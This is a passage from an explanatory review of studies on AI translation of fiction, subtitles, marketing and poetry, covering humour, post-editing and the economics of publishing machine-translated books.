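By this measure, 27.5% of human-translated paragraphs looked more like originals than like translations, compared with 21.4% for Google Translate and 15.3% for TranslateGemma. The books' age could explain some of the human advantage. The English originals date from 1800 to 1930, so an old human translation might resemble them more than a modern machine translation does.

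The trade-off between fluency and faithfulness was tiny. Griebel and Underwood measured faithfulness with COMETKiwi, and its correlation with fluency was −0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words and −0.02 for longer ones. Even the larger figure accounts for less than 1% of the variation. COMETKiwi is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness in fiction, because it scored the machine higher in the reader study. A low score may mean that the translator lost the meaning or only that they expressed it in an unexpected way. The evidence so far doesn't show that a translator has to give up much of one quality to get the other.

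### Puns, idioms and cultural references

In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models translated marketing emails from English into 15 languages. The emails came from real campaigns and contained puns, idioms, holiday references and concepts specific to North America, such as *koozies* (insulating sleeves for drinks cans). Five native speakers per language rated the translations from 0 to 3.

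| Type of phrase | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Holiday references | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 1.65 |
| Puns | 1.45 |

Holidays are probably easier to translate because a translator can keep the name or briefly explain it. Idioms need an equivalent expression, and puns need a word or sound that carries both meanings. The models left idioms in English more often than any other type of phrase. The average rating for whole emails was 1.68, with GPT-5 highest at 2.10.

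The test included only four puns and four idioms, so a different selection could change the ratings considerably. The difference between puns and idioms wasn't statistically significant. No human translators took part, so we don't know how close a professional would have come to a rating of 3. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models can do much better if someone explains the joke. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) studied 71 lines from Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote in everyday conversation. The lines came from five films, and fans had chosen them in online polls. An AI model drafted an explanation of why each line is funny or hard to translate, and a person corrected and approved it.

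In one film, the kindly head of a kindergarten plays the wolf in a children's show and introduces himself in a rhyming couplet as, roughly, a wicked, scary grey wolf who knows all about piglets. Without an explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 ended its version with "I know a thing or two about piglets", which is accurate but doesn't rhyme, so the mock menace isn't funny. With an explanation, it rhymed "so grim and gruff" with "Oh, I know my stuff". Even the researchers' approved standard translation, "I know a piglet or two", kept the humour but not the rhyme.

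With these explanations, GPT-6 Sol's translations came close to the approved ones for most of the films. The models were worse at identifying which lines mattered and why. When they searched the web, they found most, but not all, of the famous lines, and their own explanations helped less than the approved ones. The human part of the work, including approving the standard translations, took less than a day per film.

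These results may somewhat overstate how well the models translate, because the researcher who ranked the English translations had also approved the explanations and the standard versions. An AI model had also drafted the standard versions, so the study can't show whether the models match a professional subtitler.

### Subtitles, marketing and poetry

Subtitlers have little space, and viewers can't stop to think about a joke. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek stayed close to the source when subtitling cultural references, while human subtitlers more often generalised, invented something new or left the reference out. Schlüter, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Jaki compared three automatic systems and found that their subtitles were still below human standards in quality and comprehensibility.

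Automatic scoring may be more useful for subtitles than for novels. Miró Maestre and Martínez-Murillo tested it on 235 Spanish set expressions from four Pedro Almodóvar films. Metrics based on matching words barely correlated with professionals' judgments, but learned metrics and AI judges matched them much more closely. A short expression with a recognised meaning is probably easier to assess than the style of a 300-word passage.

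Blind and partially sighted viewers also depend on audio description, in which a narrator describes what is happening on screen. Sauter, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Jaki had German users compare machine-translated English descriptions with descriptions originally written in German. The users generally accepted the translations but preferred the originals. This result is fairly encouraging for films that would otherwise have no description.

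Translators have more freedom with advertising, because attracting customers matters more than matching the original. In a pilot study by Alsulami, four professional translators corrected Arabic translations of tourism promotions. Most needed less effort to correct a language model's draft than a conventional translation system's. They found the language model more creative, partly because it embellished the text, but also unpredictable. Embellishment may suit a description of a beach, but it is risky if it adds facilities that a hotel doesn't have.

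There is little direct evidence of what readers think of AI-translated poetry. In *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove measured the vocabulary and grammar of English-to-Dutch translations by four models. The models used rich language when translating fiction, but not poetry or news, and their translations tended to resemble each other. If many authors reach foreign readers through the same few models, those authors may start to sound more alike.

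Resende and Hadley are more optimistic about poetry. They argue that translators can use language models to extend their own creativity, for example by exploring a poem's sounds and cultural references before drafting. That seems sensible, because a translator can take one good rhyme from ten suggestions and ignore the rest.

### Whether post-editing narrows a translator's choices

A machine draft saves translators from starting with a blank page, but it also gives them a ready-made solution. Dorst, Nas and Zeven studied how post-editors handled metaphors in machine-translated fiction. The post-editors changed one in three metaphors. They noticed many overly literal translations but sometimes found it hard to decide whether one was acceptable. They rated the drafts as quite poor and said that correcting them took more effort than translating from scratch would have.

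Dorst and colleagues see this as support for earlier findings that post-editing limits translators' creativity and weakens their sense that the text is their own. The support is indirect, because we can't tell from a third of the metaphors being changed what the translators would have written without the draft. A better test would be to have similar translators work on the same text with and without a draft, then ask readers to compare the results.

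Better drafts might not solve the problem. Scourneau and De Faria Pires gave translation students French versions of a British newspaper editorial. Students given the more idiomatic draft seemed to make fewer edits, leave more of its errors in place and make fewer successful corrections. Patients and travellers have the same problem with fluent translations, but the students could read both languages. Professional translators may be less easily misled.

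Publishing a raw AI draft isn't a good alternative. *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026) studied ChatGPT's translations between Arabic and English with 30 professional translators and found a particularly strong need for correction in literary genres. The main weaknesses were ambiguity, figurative language and cultural nuance.

### Books that would otherwise stay untranslated

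Publishers have already started to use AI translation, and Ferstler and colleagues list several examples. Amazon offers Kindle Translate to self-published authors, and GlobeScribe sells AI translation to smaller publishers. The Japanese publisher Shogakukan launched an app with AI-assisted translations of light novels, a popular genre of short fiction, for American and Canadian readers. Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest Dutch trade publisher, announced in 2024 that it would use AI to help translate a limited number of books into English. It told the Guardian that these would be commercial fiction whose English rights it didn't expect to sell.

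The argument for publishing edited machine translations of novels is mainly about cost. Suppose a publisher expects to sell 1,500 copies of an 80,000-word novel in translation and earns $4 on each, before paying for the translation. That gives it $6,000 to spend. A professional translation at 12 cents a word costs $9,600, so the publisher would not release the book in translation. Human editing of a machine draft at 4 cents a word costs $3,200, which leaves a profit of $2,800. The author gains new readers, and no translator loses work, because nobody would have paid for a professional translation.

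Readers might well accept such a book. Participants in the reader study were willing to keep reading in more than half of their ratings for machine translations of demanding literary novels. Someone waiting for the next volume of a light novel series may care more about the plot than the prose.

Translators have good answers to parts of this argument, starting with the price. If the post-editors in the study by Dorst and colleagues are right that correcting a literary draft takes more effort than starting afresh, then 4 cents a word either underpays the editor or pays only for a superficial check. Most of the saving would then come from lower pay or lower quality, not from the software.

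It is also unclear which books would have stayed untranslated without AI. Only the publisher knows which translations it would have paid for, and it can change its mind once a cheaper option exists. Commercial fiction also provides work for translators who would like to spend more time on literary novels. Facchini (2026) reports in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026* that literary translators still worry about AI's effect on their livelihoods, a subject of research presented at that year's Frankfurt Book Fair.

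A poor translation can also hurt the author. Ferstler and colleagues point out that problems with phrasing and voice can affect what readers think of a book and its writer. Readers may blame the novelist for choppy prose, and a publisher that has already paid for one translation is unlikely to commission a second. This risk is probably greatest outside English, where the small test found a much wider gap between human and machine translation. Many untranslated books are missing from those same markets.

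Readers can only take any of this into account if they know how a book was translated, and the study suggests that most can't tell from the text. Ferstler and colleagues call for full disclosure. But if readers prefer translations they believe to be human, a publisher that labels its AI translations may sell fewer copies than one that doesn't.
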